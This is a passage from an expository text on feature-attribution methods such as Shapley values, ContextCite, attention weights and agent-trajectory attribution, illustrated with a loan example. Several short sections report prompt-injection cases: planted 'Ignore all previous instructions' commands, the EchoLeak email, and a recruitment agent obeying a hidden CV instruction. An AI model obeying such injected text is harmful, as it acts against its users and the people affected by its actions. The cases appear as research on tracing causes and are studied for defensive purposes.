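The loan formula a + b − ab shows why no other division works. Each term is nonzero only when all its features are present. Symmetry, completeness and the dummy property require a term's features to share its coefficient equally and all other features to get nothing. So a gets 1 from the first term and −1/2 from the last, and by linearity, these add up to 1/2. Any v can be written as a sum of such terms in exactly one way, so the argument applies to every model.

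With an all-zero baseline, Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for combinations of actual and baseline values. The lender that uses a + (1 − a)b² therefore gets the same attribution, (1/2, 1/2, 0), although Integrated Gradients gave it a different one.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized these values under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They also asked people to divide credit among the inputs to simple scoring rules. In one rule, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, but 2 with both. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. People's answers agreed much more with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's ideas of fair credit, which supports their plausibility more than their faithfulness.

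### Reducing the cost

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty. The simplest way to approximate the values is to add features in randomly sampled orders and average the credit each feature receives.

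KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy. They proved that LIME's weighted fit yields exact Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and a set with k of the d features has the weight

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of size k. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly on both. In the loan example the other six sets all weigh 1/3. The slopes remain 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but the intercept moves from 1/4 to 0, and the prediction for the applicant becomes 1 instead of 5/4. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. In practice, KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of sets, so its results are estimates.

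TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of steps from exponential in the number of inputs to roughly T × L × D², for T trees with up to L leaves and depth D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, however many inputs there are. They estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise explanations of their kidney-disease predictions.

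An older shortcut for trees follows only the path that the input takes. A tree that checks for missed payments first would refuse our applicant before reaching her income, so the shortcut gives the missed payment all the credit. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this amounts to considering the inputs in a single order, whereas TreeSHAP averages over all orders and gives the missed payment and her income equal credit.

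### What "removed" means

So far, an absent field has simply been zero. SHAP usually compares the applicant with a whole population instead, and fills in absent fields with values from data. There are two main ways to do this:

- Interventional removal draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the present ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

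Here x_S are the applicant's values for the features in S, X is a random case from the data, and E is an average over such cases. The two definitions agree if the features are independent of one another.

Suppose that in the lender's data, a and b are independent fair coin flips and c always equals a, so everyone in the postcode has missed a payment and nobody else has. The average refusal score is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to explain for the refused applicant.

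| Fields present | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Postcode only | 3/4 | 1 |
| Any other set | 1 | 1 |

Under interventional removal, whichever of a and b is added first is credited with the full 1/4, so the values are (1/8, 1/8, 0). Under conditional removal, learning the postcode also reveals the missed payment, so whichever of the three fields is added first is credited with the 1/4. Each field's value is therefore 1/12, including the postcode's, even though the formula does not use the postcode. The dummy property still holds because it applies to v, and the conditional v depends on the postcode.

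The name SHAP covers both conditional and interventional removal, so a reader who sees only that name cannot tell how absent features were handled. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal, but KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which makes it interventional in practice. TreeSHAP's original default estimated conditional averages from the training examples that reached each branch. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), this method still cannot credit a feature that the trees don't use, because they hold no information about it.

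### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional removal is the right definition, not just a convenient approximation. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding facts are causally related in the world. An analyst can change the postcode and keep the payment history the same, and interventional removal computes the average effect of setting inputs this way. They warn that attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse.

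Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the problem occurs in practice. They trained a linear model on ten facts about diabetes patients, and it used only three of them, but conditional removal also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden feature. They also point out that if each of a patient's values is unique in the data, any single one identifies the patient, so all features get equal credit.

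Conditional scores also depend on which fields the analyst lists. If the postcode were not on the loan form, the missed payment and low income would each score 1/8. Adding the postcode lowers both to 1/12, even though the model ignores it and low income is unrelated to it. Kumar and colleagues prove that scores shift this way whenever one feature duplicates another, and note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results.

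One argument for conditional removal is that it gives the same attributions to models that behave identically on real people. Suppose a second lender uses c + b − cb, with the postcode in place of the missed payment. Since c always equals a, both lenders make the same decision about everyone. Interventional removal gives (1/8, 1/8, 0) for the first lender and (0, 1/8, 1/8) for the second, so the second lender could reduce the postcode's attribution to zero by switching to the first lender's formula, without changing any decision. Conditional removal gives 1/12 to each field for both lenders.

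Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues demonstrated this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) with a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data, but the average interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks remained similar.

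Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. In their loan test, they ranked each applicant's fields by score and set the top ones to the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because a linear model's interventional score is the change that the test measures. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the fitted model tended to use only one gene from a group of correlated ones.

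Interventional removal seems clearly better for a refusal letter, because US lenders must name the factors they actually scored, and the first lender did not score the postcode. Conditional removal is more useful to a regulator who suspects that a permitted field is a proxy for a forbidden one, but its scores measure how informative a field is, not whether the model used it.

This dispute disappears when features are independent, but the explanation can still be unfaithful. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove that both LIME and Shapley values can credit a feature that the model uses only for other inputs. Suppose a lender refuses new customers who have missed a payment and existing customers who have an overdraft. Customer type, missed payment and overdraft are independent, and each is split 50/50 among applicants. For a new customer with both a missed payment and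 an overdraft, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the missed payment, 1/8 for the overdraft and 0 for being new. The overdraft gets credit because some of the feature sets in the calculation leave out customer type, and for those sets the calculation averages over new and existing customers. The scores are correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but a refusal letter that gave the overdraft as a reason would be wrong.

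### Inputs unlike any real one

Interventional removal combines values from different cases, which can create impossible inputs. In the loan example, it produces applicants who have missed a payment but live outside the postcode. The fixed formula gives sensible results for them, but a model trained on the data would have had no such examples and might refuse everyone for whom these two fields disagree. Its decisions about real applicants would stay the same, yet the interventional scores would change from (1/8, 1/8, 0) to 1/12 for each field. The new scores would correctly show that the model depends on the postcode, but that dependence would affect decisions only about applicants who don't exist.

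Occlusion and LIME have the same weakness, since few real photographs contain grey patches. In tables, it appears whenever one column is calculated from others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a column that is the product of two others. Changing that column alone almost always produces a row in which it no longer equals their product.

Frye and colleagues measured the resulting errors on artificial data with 20 features. In 99 percent of cases, all 20 were noisy copies of one hidden value, and in the rest, the first five copied the opposite value. A detector learned to identify these outliers without error, so a correct explanation had to rank those five features highest. Interventional Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different cases itself created outliers. Conditional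 removal made far fewer errors, but its calculations had the advantage of using the exact process that generated the data.

With real data, an analyst has to estimate those conditional distributions, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as the main disadvantage of the approach. Aas, Jullum and Løland extended KernelSHAP to do this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). They think the effort is worthwhile because assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, though they judge this by treating the conditional values as the true ones.

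*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It keeps interventional removal but runs the model only on realistic inputs, so changes in the model's behaviour on other inputs have little effect on the scores. The analyst has to decide which inputs count as realistic. Kumar and colleagues warn that without a restriction like this, a model's owner can exploit its behaviour on unrealistic inputs to produce misleading explanations.

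## Attribution for language models and agents

The methods described so far still apply to language models, but the analyst first has to decide which output to explain and how to divide the text into input features. A credit model takes a fixed set of fields and returns one score, whereas a language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The input may also include a whole article, search results or the record of everything an agent has done so far. With inputs this long, running the model again for every feature takes a lot of computation.

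### Choosing an output and a unit

A response usually makes several claims, each with its own causes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore explain one statement at a time. If the response consists of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, and the statement runs from rᵢ to rⱼ, the output is

f = P(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | context, question, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The function f is the product of the probabilities of the statement's tokens, each given all the text before it. The analyst already has the text, so computing f takes one forward pass and no new generation. One drawback is that f depends on exact wording, so it falls even if a deletion only makes the model prefer a synonym. The earlier part of the response also stays in place, so if the first sentence of an answer states a fact and the second repeats it, the second may depend mainly on the first, and the source document gets little credit.

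The input features can be tokens, words, sentences, paragraphs or documents. Smaller units locate a cause more precisely, but there are more of them and they interact strongly. Deleting "not" from "she did not miss a payment" reverses the meaning, while deleting "did" mostly just makes it ungrammatical. Sentences are a common compromise, though they interact too. If sentences in two search results state the same fact, the model can still answer if either one is deleted.

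### ContextCite

A citation can point to text that supports a statement or to text that caused the model to write it. ContextCite is a method for finding the second kind. If the model misreads a sentence in the context and writes something false as a result, that sentence should score highly even if nothing in the context supports the claim. If the model relied on knowledge from its training instead, no source should score highly.

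The method resembles LIME's linear fit, except that all random combinations count equally:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability 1/2, delete the rest, and compute the probability f of the original statement.
3. Convert f to g = log(f/(1 − f)). A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, but g can take any value, so it suits a linear formula better.
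4. Repeat this n times and fit g ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λ Σᵢ|wᵢ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The weights wᵢ are the attributions.

Suppose the loan file has three sentences, one about the missed payment, one about the low income and one about the postcode. A language model writes "Refuse" with probability 0.9 if the file contains either of the first two sentences, and 0.1 otherwise. The corresponding values of g are 2.2 and −2.2. Fitting all eight combinations of sentences without a penalty gives weights of 2.2 for the missed payment, 2.2 for the low income and 0 for the postcode. With λ = 0.1, the first two weights shrink to 2.0. Deleting one sentence at a time would give all three a score of zero. The fit is approximate. Without the penalty, it predicts a 96 percent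 chance of refusal for the full file, while the model's actual probability is 90 percent.

The penalty reduces the number of runs needed because most statements depend on only a few sources. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and answers from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of deletions at least as well as scores from gradients, attention, text similarity or single deletions. ContextCite fits the effects of deletions directly, so this test favours it over gradients and attention, but single deletions use the same kind of evidence.

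Planted instructions give better evidence because the cause is known in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid commands such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the context, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95 percent of the time. In a case like EchoLeak, this method could lead an investigator to the malicious email, but it would not show why the assistant obeyed it.

### Attention weights as explanations

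A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, and they seem to show which earlier tokens it draws on, so researchers often presented them as explanations. Jain and Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that one could often change the weights a lot without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) recount in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*.

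The architecture of language models gives reasons for caution in treating attention weights as attributions. A large attention weight has little effect if the values it multiplies are close to zero. Earlier layers also move information between tokens, so attention to one word may pick up information from another. A model also has many attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within each layer that do different things.

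The debate has since narrowed to whether attention weights predict the effect of deleting part of the text, which experiments can test. How well a simple average over all heads predicts this depends on the model. In the ContextCite tests, averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, get more reliable results by learning how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, computes

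score of a source = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from the statement to that source in head h)

They fit the coefficients θₕ to the effects of 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The scores were about as accurate as those from a separate fit with many deletions for every statement, even for a model on which averaging failed. In one example, the answer gave the lengths of a player's field goals from a football report. One head concentrated on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, which the answer mentioned, while two others attended to unrelated text.

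Attention weights are useful evidence of which inputs influenced a model's output only after someone has calibrated them for that model against the effects of deleting inputs. Without that calibration, they are weak evidence.

### Replacements and models behind an interface

Deleting a token can leave text that no one would write. Shilpika and colleagues instead keep its place in the prompt and average over everything that could stand there. For a prompt p and response r, the score of the token at position i is

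Aᵢ = log [P(r | p) / Σₜ P(r | p with t at position i) × P(t | rest of p)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, weighting each replacement by the probability the model gives it. This is conditional removal applied to text, with a similar weakness. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 99 percent likely, the sum is at least 0.99 × P(r | p). The score then cannot exceed log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, however strongly the response depends on that token. A fact that the prompt repeats may therefore get almost no credit. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to establish how reliable it is.

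Many commercial interfaces return text without these probabilities. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, designed a method for this situation. They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a separate network on them. It learns to give a low number, called energy, to prompt and response sentences that belong together, and a high number to mismatched ones. A second network then learns to choose prompt sentences for a given output sentence by minimising

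E(chosen sentences, output) − E(other sentences, output) + a penalty for choosing many

Once trained, the second network needs no further calls to the original model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. The networks could therefore attribute a decision to the postcode in a loan file even if the model does not use it. An analyst who can make more calls to the model could delete a sentence from the input and sample new responses, which also requires access only to text.

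| Method | Access needed | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one source at a time | Probability of a given text | One per source |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given text | 32 to 256 |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one, after 64,000 for training |
| Probabilistic attribution | Probability of every token | Up to one per vocabulary token, for each position |
| Energy-based networks | Text only | None after training |

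### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a fact in the prompt can affect the answer either directly or through the reasoning. Suppose a model reads a loan file, writes "The applicant missed a payment, so I should refuse" and then refuses. If an analyst deletes the missed payment from the file but leaves the reasoning in place, the refusal stays about as likely as before, and the missed payment seems not to matter. This test measures only the direct effect. If the model has to write new reasoning from the shortened file, its answer may change, because this second test also includes the effect through the reasoning. A refusal letter should reflect the second test, but the model usually has to repeat it several times because its output varies at random.

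Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a cheaper way to trace the route. Their method, AttriCoT, keeps the written reasoning fixed and scores the effect of each part of the text on every later part. For reasoning step t, it fits

average log-probability of step t's tokens ≈ γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ[prompt part s is present] + Σₖ βₖₜ[earlier step k is present]

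where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the loan example, the missed payment would get a low score for the final answer but a high one for the reasoning sentence, which would in turn get a high score for the answer. A single run without one part shows its effect on all later parts at once, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

By default, AttriCoT deletes one part at a time. Without a penalty, the fit is then exact, and each coefficient equals the drop caused by deleting that part alone. Like occlusion, this version can therefore miss a part's importance when another part repeats the same information, and models often restate facts as they reason. A second version also deletes random pairs of parts, which takes twice the computation and does slightly better.

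Wei and colleagues tested the method on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. They deleted up to a fifth of the parts in order of rank and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. On maths word problems, AttriCoT did 3 to 19 percent better than the stronger version of its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, which also masks one sentence at a time but compares the model's predictions for all possible next tokens. AttriCoT did very slightly worse on logic puzzles with one model, Qwen3-8B. It did far better than both language models that ranked the parts themselves and a shortcut that sets attention weights to zero in a single layer.

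This test uses the same kind of deletion that produces AttriCoT's scores, so it mainly shows that the effects of single deletions predict those of larger ones. It does not show how the model would have reasoned from a different prompt. Wei and colleagues also found that the prompt's relative influence falls after the first steps and rises again midway through the reasoning or later. They suggest that models are checking their answers against the question, but they haven't tested this.

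### Agents and causes many steps back

An agent's record, or trajectory, also contains tool results, stored memories and the agent's earlier actions, and the cause of an action can be far back in it. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial assistant that recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The paper's method gave the highest score to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had saved and earned money.

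Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG*, use the same method in a family of small guard models, which check trajectories for unsafe behaviour. It first reveals the trajectory step by step and records how much each step raises the log-probability of the action a:

gain of step i = log P(a | steps 1 to i) − log P(a | steps 1 to i − 1)

Shapley values average over all orders, but the gain uses only the order in which the steps occurred. If an agent learns of the missed payment in step 2 and the low income in step 3, step 2 gets log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.2 and step 3 gets 0. If the agent refused only applicants with both problems, step 3 would get all the credit.

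The method then scores each sentence s in the steps with the largest gains by adding two quantities. The first is the drop in log-probability when s is deleted from the trajectory T up to that step. The second is the log-probability given s alone, minus the log-probability given T. The term for the full text T cancels, which leaves

score of s = log P(a | s) − log P(a | T without s)

A sentence can therefore score highly just because it spells out the action.

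In the first of three case studies by Liu and colleagues, a recruitment agent reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to treat the candidate as approved, then schedules an interview. The hidden instruction gets the highest score. In the second, an agent recommends buying a company's shares after reading a sarcastic customer comment. The scores concentrate on "Absolute genius" and "Fantastic update", while the complaint about paying more for fewer features scores much lower.

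In the third example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name and assumes the user means the coworker. AgentDoG ranks this assumption above the later log entry confirming the payment, while the original model it was trained from ranks the log entry higher. Liu and colleagues, who trained AgentDoG, take this as a sign that safety training improved attribution. But the rankings were meant to explain the agent's closing message that it had sent the money, and a payment confirmation is a sensible cause of that message. The original model also gave both steps negative scores, so neither made the message more likely.

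These cases show that the method can pick out text that a reader would suspect. They don't establish that this text drove the agent, because Liu and colleagues did not delete it and rerun the agent. Liu and colleagues also report no error rate for the attributions. The probabilities come from the guard model rather than the agent that acted, and the two might give different attributions. In the third case, two models ranked the steps of one trajectory differently.

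Qian and colleagues avoided that mismatch by using Llama-3.1-70B both to act and to compute the scores. They built eight trajectories and asked five people to mark the sentences that most likely led to each action. All five had marked the method's top sentence in 94 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for both ContextCite and single deletions. These figures are 15/16 and 13/16, so the gap probably comes from two cases. Agreement with people is also a test of plausibility.

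A larger test gave much weaker results. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the stepwise gain with single deletions on 1,349 trajectories, each labelled with its main cause. The gain ranked the labelled cause first in 37 percent of trajectories and deletion in 54 percent. Deletion did better only when the cause immediately preceded the action, ranking it first 92 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the gain. In the other 62 percent of trajectories, the cause came earlier, and each method ranked it first only about 30 percent of the time. Some of these misses may reflect faulty labels, since a language model helped produce the labels and Chen and colleagues accept that some actions have other plausible explanations.

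Some failures have no single cause. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent against six criteria. The agent had lost track of the state of its task in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones, and they argue that such errors build up over many steps. They also conclude that feature attribution cannot reliably locate failures in agent runs, but they did not test this directly. They applied SHAP to a simple model that predicted success from the six criteria, so the scores explain that model and not the agent. When errors build up, explaining the first mistaken tool call may be more useful than explaining the final action.

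## What attributions provably cannot tell

A refused loan applicant may care more about whether clearing her missed payment would get her the loan than about how much each factor contributed to the refusal. Under the formula a + b − ab it would not, because her low income is enough for a refusal. A more lenient lender that refuses only applicants with both problems would use f = ab, and would accept her once she cleared the payment. Yet from the all-zero baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give both lenders the same attribution, (1/2, 1/2, 0), so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether clearing the payment would help her. Running the model once with a = 0 would show whether it does.

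*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every complete and linear method has this problem when the models are flexible enough.

### The user's question as a test

The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one feature moves by at most δ from its actual value. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower the feature to get a better result. In a check for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output. People use attributions to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

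They treat such a question as a hypothesis test. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, g₀ and g₁, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". She sees the attribution φ and applies some rule h, where h(φ) is the probability that she concludes g₁. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability that she correctly concludes g₀, over all models in the class that behave like g₀ near the input.
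- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that she correctly concludes g₁, over all models that behave like g₁ there.

A user who ignores the attribution and picks g₁ with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The two therefore add up to 1 whatever τ is, compared with 2 for a perfect rule.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the interval being studied. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the interval is enough. Second, the class of models is rich enough to contain any function that follows the chosen behaviour inside the interval and is made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition at moderate sizes. Then, for any complete and linear attribution method and any rule h,

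specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The result covers Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect something similar for conditional SHAP but haven't proved it. The loan form also falls outside the theorem, because its fields take only two values, although the two lenders show the same effect.

### Two models with the same attribution

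A feature can receive a negative attribution even when raising it would raise the output. For example, the model f(x) = x² − x has a single feature and outputs 0 at x = 1. Its slope there is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x raises the output. If the baseline is −0.8 half of the time and 0.8 the other half, the average baseline output is (1.44 − 0.16)/2 = 0.64. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output minus this average, so the attribution to x is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

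A second model equals 0.64 − 0.6x below x = 0.9 and 1 − x from there on. Its output at x = 1 is also 0 but falls as x rises, so its slope there is opposite to the first model's. At the two baseline values it outputs 1.12 and 0.16, which again average 0.64, so it gets the same attribution as the first model, −0.64.

The general proof uses the same construction. For any behaviour g inside the interval and any target score φ, the function continues outside the interval as a straight line with an adjustable slope β. By completeness, the attribution is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline, and that average depends on β because part of the baseline lies outside the interval. Some value of β therefore makes the attribution exactly φ. Linearity extends this to models with many features, since in a sum of one-feature functions each feature gets the score its own function would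 get alone.

Doing this for both g₀ and g₁ produces two models with the same φ. The rule returns the same h(φ) for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − h(φ), its sensitivity is at most h(φ), and their sum is at most 1. The same construction can produce two models that behave identically near the input but have any two attributions we choose.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of complete and linear attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear.

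Misleading cases can be common. For models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the same baseline as above, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least a quarter for a family of similar polynomials, which are much simpler than a neural network.

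### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to test whether networks trained on real data are easier to explain than the worst case. Five datasets were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, E. coli proteins and abalone age. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For 20 test inputs per dataset, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. This gave them the true answers to a recourse question (is the output higher on average when the feature increases than when it decreases?) and a spurious-feature question (does the output vary more than it does in 80 percent of comparable cases?). They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 thresholds.

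| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all cases | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | Close to guessing in almost all cases | Close to guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Close to guessing |

The test treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, which probably explains part of the poor result on recourse. Suppose an approval score rises steadily with income. An applicant who earns less than the baseline gets a negative attribution for income, although earning more would help her. Dividing the attribution by the difference between her income and the baseline would recover the correct slope. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum.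 The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible rule for interpreting the scores.

The image results are also less damaging to attribution methods than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know how one pixel affects the output.

### Gradients and direct queries

The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. For x² − x at x = 1 it is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output by about the same amount. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough δ, a gradient-based rule can separate without error the features that barely affect the output when changed by up to δ from those that affect it at least twice as much.

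However, how small δ must be depends on the model. The paper states the result for a whole class of models at once, which is too strong unless the class limits curvature. For example, the functions 0 and K(x′ − x)², where x′ is the changed value, both have zero gradient at x′ = x, but the second changes a lot within any fixed distance if K is large enough.

For questions about larger changes, the most dependable approach is to run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version for spurious features. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. The user draws n random values from a range of length δ next to the actual value, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if any output differs from the original. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the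 chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

because the output must then differ from the original over a width of at least 2ε/L. (If the change occurs right at the edge of the range, only half of that width lies inside it.) With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 percent chance.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features with the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs give an over 90 percent chance of finding the change. Random sampling does much worse if the change is confined to a corner of the region, but a regular grid does not. Three evenly spaced values per feature leave no point more than 0.01 from the grid in any feature, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs are certain to find the change. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no choice of runs avoids exponential growth in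 the worst case.

Many practical questions take far fewer runs to answer. One run answers the applicant's question about her missed payment, and eight runs cover everything the loan model can do. Direct queries share a weakness with removal methods, since a changed input may be unlike any real one. But the user can see exactly which inputs she tested, whereas an attribution combines the results from many inputs into one number.

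### Rankings of correlated features

A second impossibility result concerns what happens when a developer trains the same kind of model again. Features are collinear if they are so strongly correlated that one can largely stand in for another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features can have all three of these properties:

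- Faithful: if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a given model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce, for example with different random seeds.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions summing to a difference in output.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. A faithful ranking only has to match the attribution scores, even if those scores don't reflect what the model computed.

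The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means for any two collinear features j and k, training can produce one model in which j has the higher attribution and another in which k does. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for the second model, but k has the higher attribution there, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

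Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but their formulas for the size of the effect also need axioms about how particular kinds of model are trained. The logic was never much in doubt, since one list cannot agree with two lists that contradict each other. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often retrained models disagree.

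Feature rankings can differ a lot between models. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2 percent, because one of those features was clearly more important. Instability therefore requires features to be similar in importance as well as correlated, but it is unclear how similar. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, the ranks swapped in 48 percent of comparisons in one of their experiments and in none in another. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed some instability.

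Their remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains many models, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them, and reports features as tied if their averages are too close to separate. On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the rate of changed orderings from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. For the two tumour measures, the rate was still 30 percent with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero with 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so they were probably comparing the same average with itself. Their formula calls for about 120 models.

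DASH also measures which features models of this kind tend to rely on, rather than which ones a particular model relies on. Suppose that training is equally likely to produce a + b − ab or c + b − cb, which make the same decisions when the postcode always matches the missed payment. The refused applicant's interventional scores were (1/8, 1/8, 0) under the first formula and (0, 1/8, 1/8) under the second, so the average is (1/16, 1/8, 1/16). Low income ranks first in the average, although each model gives it the same credit as the other field it uses. DASH averages absolute scores over many applicants, but the pattern is the same.

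Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders use DASH in refusal letters, so that the stated reasons don't depend on a random seed. This seems wrong for a lender that decides with a single model. If that model uses the postcode and ignores the missed payment, a letter based on DASH's average would still give the two equal weight. US law requires the letter to state the factors actually scored. An explanation can change after retraining because the model's reasons have changed. Caraker and colleagues do recommend single-model scores, with a warning about instability, for debugging a deployed model.

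### How far the theorems reach

The attribution of −0.64 is correct, since the output is 0.64 below its average over the baseline. Neither theorem shows that such scores are wrong. The mistake is to use them to predict how the output changes when x changes slightly.

Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP give a score of zero to any feature the model does not use. A nonzero score therefore proves, barring approximation error, that the model uses the feature for some input, though perhaps not for the one being explained. But the model may still use a feature that scores zero.

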